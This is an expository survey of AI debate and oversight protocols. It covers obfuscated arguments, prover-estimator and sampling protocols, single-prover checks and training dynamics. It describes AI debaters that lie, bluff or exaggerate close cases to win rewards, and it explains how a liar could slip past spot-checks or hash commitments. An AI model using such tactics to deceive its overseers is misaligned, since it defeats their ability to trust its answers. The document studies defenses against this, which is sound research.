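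Independence was a difficult assumption even before the correction. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* develops this problem, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had left open. Establishing that pieces of evidence are independent requires knowing where they came from, such as whether two studies used the same data, and asking people about each piece separately can't establish it. Wrongly assuming independence could also make the protocol unsafe, because the debate would then be about the outcome of a vote that no longer tracks the truth.

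### Which real arguments qualify

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics when Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the first version in June 2025, but she didn't think the paper should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in its title a bit misleading. A protocol can always achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, including honest ones, and she thought the new protocol didn't solve the examples she and Christiano had published.

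She saw two kinds of hope. One was that the problem rarely arises in practice. Her recipe for building an obfuscated argument about any subject might not work, or debaters might usually have a short, stable argument for whatever they know. She thought exceptions were easy to find, such as Christiano's example of a system that learns to translate without seeing any translated text, but might be rare. The honest debaters in her physics experiments had perhaps used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

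The other hope is a protocol that accepts a fragile argument when the debaters would know where to look for a flaw. In the RSA example, a debater who understands the mathematics can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma about the primality test is right, but has no comparable way to tell which range contains a factor. Prover-estimator debate doesn't use this difference to decide which arguments get a guarantee. Even the protocol Barnes had in mind would leave out anything a model knows but can't support with an argument people understand.

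Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes replied that the definition seemed to rule out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. She added that stability trades off against compactness, and that what matters is how quickly a debate produces evidence about which side is lying. The corrected definition is less strict because it allows errors to grow, but her point about proofs still applies to the size of the reward.

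Irving's third requirement is that Alice must know how to answer her own sub-claims. Otherwise she could rewrite her claim as a statement about polynomials, much as Shamir's proof does. The rewritten claim would always have plenty of independent evidence, but in the form of values she can't compute. This requirement limits how much ingenuity can help, because Alice has to build a stable argument from things she already understands.

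Irving otherwise agreed with Barnes that the open question was empirical. He said most experiments since hers had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and he hoped for more debates between people and for datasets designed to provoke the problem. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She wanted to measure success by whether they reach the right answer with very high reliability, rather than whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

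Jacob Pfau thought that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should update significantly on learning that these arguments threaten only completeness. He agreed that finding out how often stable arguments exist was a priority, and suggested a test. The debaters, but not the judge, see a textbook's proof of theorem X and argue over whether it uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is correct but unusual, so the judge can't settle the question by checking steps. The honest debater has to argue about what makes a proof natural, much as a researcher does when giving advice. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this case.

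## Debate by sampling sub-claims: a fixed honest strategy for each side

In prover-estimator debate, Bob must find probabilities good enough that one particular Alice can't exploit them, and nobody has a feasible method for doing this. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen, gives Bob an easier task. Alice says whether each sub-claim is true, and Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with weights he calculates from her answers and the structure of her argument. He doesn't need to know or estimate which of her answers are false. The new protocol covers the same questions as prover-estimator debate, namely those with sufficiently stable arguments.

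### The rules

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the rule for deciding a claim from its q sub-claims, the number of levels d, and a limit ρ on how sensitive an argument may be. Alice opens by answering the question "yes" or "no". Each level then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the disputed claim into q sub-claims and says whether each is true. Under the agreed rule, these answers must lead to the answer she has already given for the claim, or she loses.
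2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random. The debate moves to that sub-claim, and Alice has to defend the answer she gave for it.

After d levels, the judge settles the last sub-claim. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer, and Bob wins if not.

The paper's running example is an AI agent that has finished a research project in social science. Suppose Alice defends one of the project's statistical assumptions by saying that most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. She says that 66 of the 99 papers qualify. If a majority don't actually qualify, then at most 49 do, and she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, so he has at least a 26% chance of finding a false claim. If she had said that only 50 papers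 qualify, one false claim could have been enough to change the result, and Bob would have had a 2% chance of finding it.

### Fractional block sensitivity

The calculation in step 2 extends this reasoning to any rule. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing all of Alice's answers to them would reverse the result. When she claims 66 papers out of 99, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block.

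Fractional block sensitivity, or fbs, measures how many sensitive blocks fit into the argument without overlapping too much. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least zero, so that the blocks containing any one sub-claim i have a total weight of at most 1. The fbs is the largest total weight possible:

fbs = max Σ_B w_B, where Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ 1 for every sub-claim i.

This is a linear program, meaning a problem of maximising or minimising a weighted sum under limits on other weighted sums. Every linear program has a partner called its dual. Here the dual puts weights t_i of at least zero on the sub-claims, so that every sensitive block contains a total weight of at least 1, and makes their sum as small as possible:

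fbs = min Σ_i t_i, where Σ_{i in B} t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two programs as packing the blocks and hitting them. Their optimal values are always equal, so if a packing and a hitting have the same total, both are optimal.

When 66 of the 99 papers are supporting, we can give equal weight to every block of 17 supporting papers. Each supporting paper is in 17/66 of these blocks, so the blocks' total weight can reach 66/17 before any paper exceeds its limit of 1. For the dual, we give each supporting paper a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 papers zero. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 supporting papers, so its weight is at least 1. The papers' total weight is also 66/17, so the fractional block sensitivity (fbs) is 66/17, or about 3.9.

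When 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, each supporting paper is a sensitive block by itself. Giving each of these blocks a weight of 1 produces a packing with total weight 50, and giving each of the 50 papers a weight of 1 produces a hitting set with total weight 50.

| Alice's argument | Fewest errors that reverse the result | fbs |
|---|---|---|
| A majority is needed, and she claims 99 of 99 | 50 | 99/50 ≈ 2.0 |
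| A majority is needed, and she claims 66 of 99 | 17 | 66/17 ≈ 3.9 |
| A majority is needed, and she claims 50 of 99 | 1 | 50 |
| All 99 are needed, and she claims all 99 | 1 | 99 |

Bob draws sub-claim i with probability equal to its weight t_i divided by the sum of the weights, so he checks most often where an error would matter most. Suppose a drug works if its trial database is genuine and most of nine trials found an effect. Alice makes ten sub-claims, one that the database is genuine and one for each trial that it found an effect. The conclusion changes only if she is wrong about the database or about at least five trials. The best weights are 1 for the database and 1/5 for each trial, which add up to 2.8. Bob therefore checks the database 36% of the time and each trial 7% of the time. If he chose among all ten with equal probability, he would catch a lie about the database only 10%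 of the time.

If Bob objects that an argument is too sensitive, he can prove it by listing sensitive blocks whose weights add up to more than ρ. He never needs to list more than q blocks, and anyone can check the list by applying the agreed rule to each block. Bob therefore can't win with a false objection.

The measure comes from query complexity, the study of how much of an input an algorithm must read. *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Kulkarni and Tal, 2016) credits Tal and, independently, Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan with introducing the measure. Up to a constant factor, it equals a quantity Aaronson defined earlier, the number of places a randomised checker must inspect in an untrusted proof. A checker who didn't use randomness would have to read 50 of Alice's 66 papers to be sure of a majority.

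The fbs of a split, calculated at the true answers, also determines its stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the split is ρ-stable exactly when this value is at most ρ. Their proof uses the patterns of answers to which Bob gives probabilities in prover-estimator debate. Each pattern differs from the truth on some set of sub-claims. If Bob misstates no sub-claim by more than ε, dividing the probabilities of these sets by ε gives weights that satisfy the constraints of the packing program. The chance that his patterns reverse the result is therefore at most ε × fbs.

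### Why a lie is caught

Suppose Alice is defending a false answer and has passed both checks. Let B be the set of sub-claims that she has answered wrongly.

- B can't be empty. If all her answers were right, the agreed rule would give the true result, but it gives her false one.
- B is a sensitive block, because reversing her answers on B makes them all true and so reverses the result.
- By the dual program, the sub-claims in B have a total weight of at least 1. All the sub-claims together have a weight of at most ρ, because her argument passed the sensitivity check.

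Bob therefore picks a sub-claim in B with probability at least 1/ρ. If he does, Alice starts the next level defending another false answer, and the same reasoning applies however she splits it. After d levels, the probability that she has lost by breaking a rule or has to defend a false answer before the judge is at least

(1/ρ)^d = ρ^(−d).

With ρ = 4 and d = 5, each debate catches a liar with probability at least 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. If every claim splits into 99 sub-claims, the full tree has 99⁵ claims at the bottom, about 9.5 billion. The protocol doesn't need to search the whole tree because a stable argument for a false answer must contain many false sub-claims.

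An honest Alice never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses once. A lying Alice has at most a 50% chance of winning every debate after 710 debates, and at most a 1% chance after 4,714. In general, about ρ^d × ln(1/δ) debates reduce the chance of missing a lie to δ. An honest Alice has to answer 99 sub-claims at each of the five levels, or 495 per debate, which is also far fewer than 9.5 billion.

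This rule makes no allowance for honest mistakes, though. The theorem assumes that Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and that the judge is always right. If an honest Alice lost one debate in a thousand because she or the judge made a mistake, she would survive 4,714 debates less than 1% of the time, about as often as the liar. The judge could allow a few losses, but this helps only if honest mistakes are much rarer than 1 in ρ^d.

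### What improves on prover-estimator debate

| | Prover-estimator debate | Sampling protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the next sub-claim | Alice | Bob, at random |
| What Bob needs | Probabilities tailored to Alice's whole strategy | The agreed rule and Alice's stated answers |
| Guarantee against lies | On average over many questions | On each question |
| Average cost to Alice of a false answer (ρ = 4, d = 5) | About 1/4,096 | At least 1/1,024 |

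The most important change is that Bob's strategy is explicit. He solves a linear program and draws a random number, and neither step requires knowing the true answers to the sub-claims. Developers could write this strategy as an ordinary program instead of training Bob, so he couldn't gradually stop checking once Alice became honest. This makes it less clear why the protocol needs a second AI.

Bob's calculation can take a long time. Linear programs can be solved in time polynomial in their size, but the dual has one constraint for every sensitive block, and q sub-claims can have up to 2^q − 1 sensitive blocks. For a majority vote, the solution is obvious from symmetry. For an arbitrary rule with 99 sub-claims, the program would be too large to write down, so the calculation is practical only if q is small or the rule has a convenient structure.

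The earlier theorem did not rule out lies on rare but dangerous questions. The sampling protocol's guarantee holds for each question, so a lie is as likely to fail on a rare question as on a common one.

However, honesty wins only on questions with a stable argument. Suppose exactly 50 of 99 papers support a claim, ρ is 4, the judge checks the chosen paper directly, and Alice has no other way to argue. If she honestly reports 50 papers, she loses because the fbs is 50, which exceeds ρ. If she reports 66, she passes the sensitivity check and loses only if Bob picks one of the 16 false reports, so she wins 76% of the time. She could also deny the claim by reporting only 33 supporting papers, which wins 74% of the time. A single debate therefore rewards exaggeration when the evidence is close. Either lie has less than a 1% chance of surviving 17 debates, so almost no answer gets through. That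 is safe for a user, but a system trained on single debates could learn to overstate close cases unless it is allowed to decline to answer them.

In the example, Alice's penalty for lying is four times as large as before, but this is a small change, and developers still need on the order of ρ^d debates to see a lie caught.

### Is honesty a dominant strategy?

Li and colleagues say that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, and expect this to make training more stable. A dominant strategy is one that dominates all the alternatives. UBC's lecture slides *Minmax and Dominance* (2006) define three kinds of dominance. One strategy strictly dominates another if it does better against every opponent, weakly dominates it if it never does worse and sometimes does better, and very weakly dominates it if it never does worse.

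If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every sub-claim, her honest strategy meets the very weak definition, because it wins every debate against every Bob and no strategy can do better. Honesty also weakly dominates any strategy that gives a false answer, because a sampling Bob will sometimes catch the lie. It doesn't strictly dominate lying, since a Bob who always picks sub-claims that Alice answered truthfully never catches her.

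Bob's sampling isn't dominant in a single debate. Suppose that only 49 of the 99 papers support the claim, Alice says that 66 do, and the judge checks the paper Bob picks. Bob wins 26% of the time by sampling, but he always wins if he knows one of the 17 false reports and picks that paper. Even without that knowledge, picking paper 12 in every debate does better than sampling against any Alice who has lied about paper 12. Etessami, in *Strategic Games*, defines a dominant randomised strategy as one that does at least as well as every alternative against every opponent, so one such Alice is a counterexample.

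Bob's strategy is called a maxmin strategy because it makes his worst result as good as possible. In a small game where Alice chooses a sensitive block to lie about and Bob picks a sub-claim without knowing her choice, he can draw sub-claims in proportion to the weights t_i. He then hits her block with probability at least 1/fbs, whichever block she chose. Alice can keep that probability from exceeding 1/fbs by choosing blocks in proportion to the weights w_B. The two linear programs are the two sides of the minimax theorem for this game.

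Repetition brings Bob's strategy closer to being dominant. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* treats an approximately dominant strategy as a slightly less ambitious goal than a dominant one. In a game with payoffs between 0 and 1, a strategy is approximately dominant if no alternative does better by more than some small ε, whatever the other players do.

That 2021 paper relaxes the requirement because exact dominance is often impossible. Suppose Alice's answer is wrong and one loss in N debates is enough to defeat her. If Bob samples, he wins with probability at least 1 − (1 − ρ^(−d))^N, so no other strategy can improve his chance of winning by more than (1 − ρ^(−d))^N. This bound falls below ε after about ρ^d × ln(1/ε) debates. With ρ = 4, d = 5 and ε = 1%, this is about 4,700 debates.

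Even this holds only when Alice's main answer is wrong. Suppose she correctly says that a majority of papers support a claim, but one of the 33 papers she lists as unsupportive does support it. Bob's weights for those 33 papers are zero, so sampling will never expose the mistake, however often they repeat the debate. If Bob knows about the mistake, he can pick that paper and win. Sampling's failure to find it does not harm accuracy, because a win for Bob would only punish a correct answer. But training Bob to win gives him a reason to look for irrelevant mistakes as well as to sample.

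The conclusion about equilibrium holds whether or not honesty is a dominant strategy. On a question with a stable argument that Alice can answer fully, she can guarantee a win by being honest, and any strategy that sometimes gives a false answer does worse if Bob samples sub-claims. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore honest on that question, and neither debater has to commit first.

Near an equilibrium, the size of the penalty matters again. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and neither debater can gain more than α by changing strategy, then the probability w that Alice lies on a given question satisfies w × ρ^(−d) ≤ 2α. Keeping w below 1% with ρ = 4 and d = 5 requires α to be below about five millionths. If each reward depended on 4,714 debates instead of one, an α of about half a percentage point would be enough, but each reward would take thousands of times as much computation.

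### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that the cost of order ρ^d is unavoidable as long as people's judgement is a black box. They combine an honest Bob and the judge into a single checker, who sees Alice's whole tree, may talk to her freely, and may ask for human judgements in any order. If every split has an fbs of at least ρ at the true answers, a checker who is right with probability at least 1 − ε needs at least

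(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

judgements. For ρ = 4, d = 5 and 99% reliability, this is about 1,004, compared with 4,714 for repeated sampling. The two figures differ by a factor that depends on the required reliability and not on the size of the tree.

The majority vote shows how the proof works. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and a checker reads m papers, chosen by any method. Take the 17 supporting papers it is least likely to read. On average it reads at most 17m/66 of them. Now suppose people would reject exactly those 17 papers. This reverses the correct result, but the checker sees no difference unless it reads one of them. If it reads only one paper, it notices the change at most 26% of the time, the same rate a sampling Bob achieves.

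With more levels, the proof finds a rarely checked block at the top, then one inside each of its members, and so on. The checker's chance of looking in the right place falls by a factor of ρ at each level. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) had already shown that when the outputs of one function become the inputs of another, their fractional certificate complexities multiply under fairly general conditions. This theory gives the same ρ^d bound when the claims at the bottom are independent.

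The result is stronger than a worst-case bound because it applies to each tree separately, but it depends on several assumptions. The claims at the bottom must all be different questions, since a checker could settle a hundred copies of one question with a single judgement. Alice must be able to say the same things whether or not the hidden block is false. People's answers to some questions must reveal nothing about their answers to others.

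The bound counts the judgements Bob predicts as well as those people make. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid counting this kind of work in their study of how few bits a judge must read, because they give the debaters unlimited power to search for the flaw. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement for the whole tree, but the debaters' work would grow as q^d. If Bob can predict human judgements accurately, he could likewise explore a few thousand branches himself and show the judge only one that he expects to win. The lower bound is therefore mainly about how much the debaters must search, and much less about human time.

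Going further would require information that the black-box model leaves out. For example, a debater may have learned which kinds of claim people tend to reject, or where mistakes usually occur in a certain kind of argument. Barnes hopes for a protocol that accepts fragile arguments when the debaters would know where to look for mistakes, and such a protocol depends on this kind of knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest using the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, or relaxing the black-box assumption in some other way. They think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, as the strongest single-prover proofs would require.

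### Arguments in which every step must hold

When an argument needs all its steps, as a proof does, each of the q sub-claims is a sensitive block by itself, so ρ equals q, just as in prover-estimator debate. The guarantee of ρ^(−d) then becomes q^(−d), which is no better than the chance of finding a single flaw by picking one claim at random from the bottom of the tree.

With ten steps at each of five levels, there are 100,000 claims at the bottom. Catching a single hidden flaw with 99% probability takes about 460,000 debates, because random draws often repeat a claim Bob has already checked. Checking every claim once would take 100,000 judgements and would certainly find the flaw. Any black-box method that is right 99% of the time needs at least 98,000 judgements, by the lower bound.

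Repeated halving doesn't help Alice here either. Each split has an fbs of only 2, but she needs 17 levels to cover 100,000 steps, and 2¹⁷ is 131,072.

Obfuscated arguments of the kind Barnes and Christiano constructed, with one flaw hidden among 2^k statements, have exactly this form. The sampling protocol keeps these arguments from winning by rejecting them as too sensitive or by requiring enough debates to search the whole tree. It doesn't find the flaw any faster, and it treats honest proofs of the same shape the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might use Lean proofs for mathematical sub-claims and debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. This division would leave out contracts, which can be as fragile as proofs but which no proof checker can interpret.

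## Checking one AI without an opponent

In the sampling protocol, an ordinary program could play Bob's part, so the judge may not need a second AI at all. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML in July, describes ways to check a single AI without an opponent.

They drop the opponent because, they say, debate needs two models with the right incentives and equal computing ability, and one of the two must be truthful. The last requirement worries them most because it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true in a given setting.

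### Does debate assume an honest debater?

Irving and colleagues hoped that the rewards would make both debaters honest, rather than assuming that either would be truthful. UK AISI similarly describes its work on debate as using theory about training equilibria to train honest systems. On this view, a debater that would lie for a reward does no harm as long as its opponent gets more reward by exposing the lie.

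This reply addresses the debaters' motives but answers only part of the objection. Soundness still depends on Bob exposing the lie. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) call the honesty of one debater a strong assumption in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, and the reply replaces that assumption with the assumption that training has worked. UK AISI acknowledges in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that debate also needs guarantees about exploration during training, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input.

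Some protocols don't need the debaters to be equally able. Doubly-efficient debate allows for a much stronger liar, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* emphasises, and so does the sampling protocol. The objection has more force against prover-estimator debate and the 2018 game, where a stronger Alice could use flaws that Bob can't find.

### One changed answer

Shamir's single-prover proofs fail when a computation consults a black-box oracle, and no other method can fully replace them. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved this for oracles whose answers are random (the "random oracle model", or ROM) in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*. For some computations of t steps, a judge with a single prover needs a number of oracle queries proportional to t, about as many as running the computation without help.

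The reasoning from the earlier odd-or-even example also applies to a task of ordinary size. Suppose the task involves a million human judgements. Alice picks one at random, pretends it went the other way, and sends exactly the messages an honest Alice would send if it had. A judge with a thousand queries has only a one in a thousand chance of asking about that judgement.

The lie takes Alice no more computation than an honest proof. The result therefore also rules out what cryptographers call arguments, which are protocols that only have to withstand liars with limited computing power.

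The proof works because a single answer can reverse the result and Alice can change that answer without changing any others. Chen and colleagues study computations that tolerate some wrong answers and oracles whose answers are so closely related that nobody can change just one.

### Spot-checking a robust computation

A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose ε is 1% and the computation uses a million human judgements. If the correct output is "no", any record of judgements that leads to "yes" must contain more than 10,000 wrong ones. A small random sample is therefore likely to catch a wrong one, however long the record is, as with the earlier arguments that need many wrong steps. The chance of missing every wrong judgement is at most about 13% with 200 checks and 1% with 459.

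The record is too long for the judge to read, so Alice keeps it. If she could wait to hear which entries the judge wants, she would answer those truthfully and lie about the others. She therefore has to fix the whole record first. In one protocol she does this with a hash tree, which condenses the record into a short fingerprint:

1. Alice carries out the computation, records every question and answer, and sends the judge the fingerprint.
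2. Using a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992, she proves that she knows a record that matches the fingerprint, follows the steps of the computation and ends in "yes". This proof takes the recorded answers as given, so it never consults the oracle.
3. The judge names 2/ε random entries, and Alice reveals them with short proofs that they belong to the record.
4. The judge puts those questions to people and accepts only if all their answers match.

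To change an entry afterwards, Alice would need two records with the same fingerprint. Cryptographers believe finding such a pair is infeasible for a good hash function, but a prover with unlimited computing power could do it. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are a reason to be cautious about such beliefs when the prover is a very capable AI.

### How checksums hold Alice to one record

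Chen and colleagues also give protocols that work against any liar, however powerful. These use a kind of interactive proof in which the judge reads a few entries of a long record and rejects it if it is far from every acceptable record. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the judge can check each entry that Alice supplies, using the oracle to check the answer and an ordinary interactive proof to check that the question is part of the computation. Alice can then safely supply only true entries. If she falsely claims "yes", the true record is far from any that leads to "yes", so the judge rejects it.

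Often, though, later questions depend on earlier answers. A reviewer might first judge which studies have clear flaws, then ask different questions about the rest. To check a later answer, the judge needs the earlier ones but can only spot-check them, and many slightly altered versions would pass. Alice could wait to see which later answers the judge asks for and then choose the version that suits her.

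To prevent this, Alice must send a checksum for each level of questions and answers before the checking starts. A checksum is a string calculated from everything in that level. Suppose the spot-checks limit her to versions that differ from the correct one in at most r places. Any two such versions differ in at most 2r places, and the checksum is designed to be different for any two versions that close. So at most one version that could pass the spot-checks matches the checksum she sent, and she can't switch to another.

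A very different record might have the same checksum, but the spot-checks would probably expose it. The checksums don't rely on any cryptographic assumption, but their length grows in proportion to r, which is about 10,000 here. Software can do this part of the judge's work, and people still answer only the sampled questions.

### One query to an algebraic oracle

The other approach assumes that the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Shamir's method relies on the fact that two different polynomials of this kind agree at only a few points. The same fact prevents Alice from changing one answer while keeping the rest the same, which is why Barbara and colleagues doubt that their technique extends to such oracles.

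For example, suppose the field is the remainders after division by 101, the oracle squares its input, and the computation queries the oracle at 3, 5 and 7. The polynomial G(i) = 2i + 1 gives these queries at i = 1, 2 and 3, and F(i) = (2i + 1)² gives the answers 9, 25 and 49. Suppose Alice claims that the second answer is 26. She has to commit in advance to G and to a quadratic that passes through 9, 26 and 49, which agrees with F only at i = 1 and i = 3. The judge picks a random u from the field's 101 elements, Alice reveals the values of her two polynomials at u, and the judge queries the oracle at G(u). The oracle's answer matches Alice's value only if u is 1 or 3, so a single query exposes the lie about 98% of the time.

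The actual protocol uses a much larger field. If the field has 2¹²⁸ elements, the computation takes a million steps and the oracle has degree 1,000, a false answer would pass this check with probability below 10⁻²⁹. Alice's commitments rely on cryptography, so the guarantee holds only against liars with limited computing power.

| Setting | Works against | Judge's oracle queries | Chance that a false answer passes |
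|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | Any liar | σ/ε | 2^(−σ) |
| Robust, d levels of dependent questions | Any liar | σd/ε | 2^(−σ) |
| Robust, with or without dependent questions | Computationally limited liars | 1/ε | ½ |
| Low-degree oracle | Computationally limited liars | 1 | Negligible |

(The query counts for robust computations leave out constant factors, and the one with d levels also leaves out logarithmic factors. The judge chooses σ, and can repeat the protocol with a ½ chance of error to reduce it.)

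### What the judge gains and loses without Bob

Soundness no longer needs an equilibrium argument, because it holds on each question as long as the judge follows the rules, whatever Alice learned in training. If training goes badly, Alice fails to prove true answers, which makes her less useful but doesn't lead the judge to accept false ones.

But without Bob, the judge needs about 1/ε judgements and can't check fragile computations, where a single answer can change the result. Doubly-efficient debate can check a million-step task with one human judgement even if every step matters, because Bob finds the error.

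Robustness resembles the stability that prover-estimator debate and the sampling protocol require, but it is stricter. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* shows that an ε-robust computation has fractional block sensitivity of at most about 1/ε. Low sensitivity doesn't guarantee robustness, however, because robustness counts every answer equally. In the earlier drug example, one wrong answer about the trial database reverses the conclusion, so the argument isn't robust, although its sensitivity is only 2.8. Chen and colleagues' definition also requires robustness on every question of a given length, which excludes a simple majority vote if even one question has a narrow majority. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) requires robustness only on the question being asked, and only if the correct answer is "no".

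Alice must also carry out the whole computation, which has to be fixed in advance. In the sampling protocol, she chooses how to split each claim as she goes and answers only the sub-claims along one path. A single-prover version of the earlier example would need an agreed procedure covering all 9.5 billion bottom-level claims, and Alice would have to answer every one. As in doubly-efficient debate, requiring the complete record rules out obfuscated arguments. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check tasks whose procedure nobody can describe.

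### Does human judgement qualify?

Chen and colleagues defend robustness much as Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend stability, by pointing to human error. They also suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This defense is plausible for surveys and literature reviews with a clear margin, but contracts, including the long one in their opening example, are again a hard case.

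Redundancy of this kind doesn't help with the contract. Suppose it has 1,000 passages and nine people vote on each. Five wrong votes on one passage can still reverse the verdict, though they are only 1 in 1,800 of all votes. A judge sampling votes at random would need on the order of 1,800 judgements to find one of them, while asking one person about each passage takes only 1,000. Chen and colleagues list as open problems how to formalize redundancy and which realistic tasks are robust.

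Even for a robust task, Alice has to predict people's answers very accurately. If she is honest but wrong about one judgement in a hundred, she passes all 200 checks only 13% of the time. The judge could allow a few mismatches, but Alice's error rate would then have to be well below ε.

Human judgement almost certainly doesn't meet the algebraic condition. The judge has to ask about G(u), and a random element of a huge field doesn't correspond to any question a person could understand. A database is a better candidate, because a standard construction extends its entries to a low-degree polynomial. Someone the judge trusts would still have to evaluate that polynomial at the random point. Chen and colleagues regard this protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

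In autumn 2026, Chiesa and colleagues and Goldwasser and Kalai independently proposed having the oracle sign its answers. For example, a laboratory could attach a digital signature to each test result. Alice then proves that she holds a validly signed answer to every question in the computation. She can't forge a signature, so the judge doesn't have to query the oracle, and the computation doesn't have to be robust. But the judge has to trust the signer, and when the oracle is a person, that person must answer every question in the computation and sign each answer, so a review that depends on a million human judgements would still need people to make all of them.

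## Whether trained debaters become honest

Unlike a single-prover check, debate depends on training Bob to search well for errors and Alice to respond by telling the truth. The theorems describe debaters already at or near an equilibrium, but don't show how training a language model would get there.

### What training has to produce

| Protocol | Result about play | What training has to produce |
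|---|---|---|
| 2018 debate | With optimal play, the side with the correct answer wins | Two debaters who play optimally, through self-play |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Alice's transcript is correct in every equilibrium | A Bob who can find her first error and keeps looking for one |
| Prover-estimator debate | Alice is mostly right in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium that she leads | A Bob who stays close to his best reply as Alice changes |
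| Sampling protocol | A lie about a question with a stable argument loses with a known probability | An Alice who learns to win against a fixed program |

The sampling protocol is the least demanding to train. If Bob is an ordinary program, Alice's opponent never changes, so training her is a standard reinforcement learning problem. But she still has to learn from a penalty that may occur only once in ρ^d debates.

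Prover-estimator debate places the greatest demands on training, because Bob's good replies depend on the particular Alice he faces. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using standard training methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria, and updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The toy game of bluffing and checking shows why the schedule matters. If Bob checks 40% of the time, Alice gains 0.2 on average by bluffing, so an update then trains her to bluff. If a few extra updates first raise Bob's checking rate to 60%, she loses 0.2 on average by bluffing, and the same kind of update trains her to be honest.

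No theorem gives the number of updates Bob needs. With ten sub-claims, the soundness proof allows for up to 920,000 corrections, although Bob may need only a few after a small change to Alice if he already has a good reply. UK AISI calls its evidence on this point weak. Algorithms can compute Stackelberg equilibria in polynomial time for games small enough to write out as a table, but nobody can write out every strategy available to a language model.

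### Learning in very large games

Some theory does cover games that are too large to write out. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies players who choose among N possible statements. If a statement is n bits long, N is 2ⁿ, so even 100-bit statements give about 10³⁰ options.

Regret measures how well a player learns. A player's regret after T games is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single statement every time against the same moves by the opponent. If both players' regret grows more slowly than T, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which neither player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed choice. In a zero-sum game, each player's average strategy then secures the value of the game.

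A player can't compare 10³⁰ statements one by one, so Chen, Chen and colleagues assume an oracle that instantly returns the best response to everything the opponent has done so far. The oracle alone isn't enough, because an earlier lower bound implies that an efficient algorithm using it can still have regret of order √N, where N is the number of possible statements. For statements of 100 bits, that is about 10¹⁵. This is partly because a player who always makes the best response to the past is predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows this rule can win every throw.

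Adding noise solves the problem. Before each game, the player adds a random bonus to the past score of every statement and then picks the highest total. With an oracle that can do this, regret is at most of order

√(T × ln N).

For 100-bit statements and a million games, the total regret is about 8,300, or less than 0.01 per game. The paper's own algorithm also controls a second kind of regret, which matters more in games that aren't zero-sum. In small experiments with language models, adding noise improved debate outcomes in some settings.

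These results are encouraging about the size of the game, but they rely on an oracle that finds the best reply to a debater's entire history. No training method is known to provide one, and finding such replies is most of what training is supposed to achieve. The required precision is also an obstacle. With ρ = 4 and ten rounds, prover-estimator debate needs a tolerance of about two billionths. Ignoring constant factors, the regret bound reaches that level only after about 10¹⁹ games. This is a worst-case bound, and real training may do much better, as self-play did in Go.

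The guarantee also applies to average play over the whole of training. In rock-paper-scissors, two learners can cycle through the three moves forever while each learner's average play settles at one third for each move. Developers would deploy the latest version of Alice, not an average of all her versions, and the latest version might have just learned to bluff again.

### Judge accuracy is a different question

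Most early experiments with language models tested whether a weak judge judges more accurately after reading a debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarises this history. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) had good results with models that knew things the judge did not, and an earlier paper led by Kenton (2024) had mixed results when the models lacked that advantage.

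Arnesen, Rein and Michael, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), were the first to show that training the debaters could raise the judge's accuracy, but they assigned the sides, so a debater had to defend a wrong answer half the time. More recently, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, did not train the debaters. They found that debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer, once the weak judge reached a certain level of ability.

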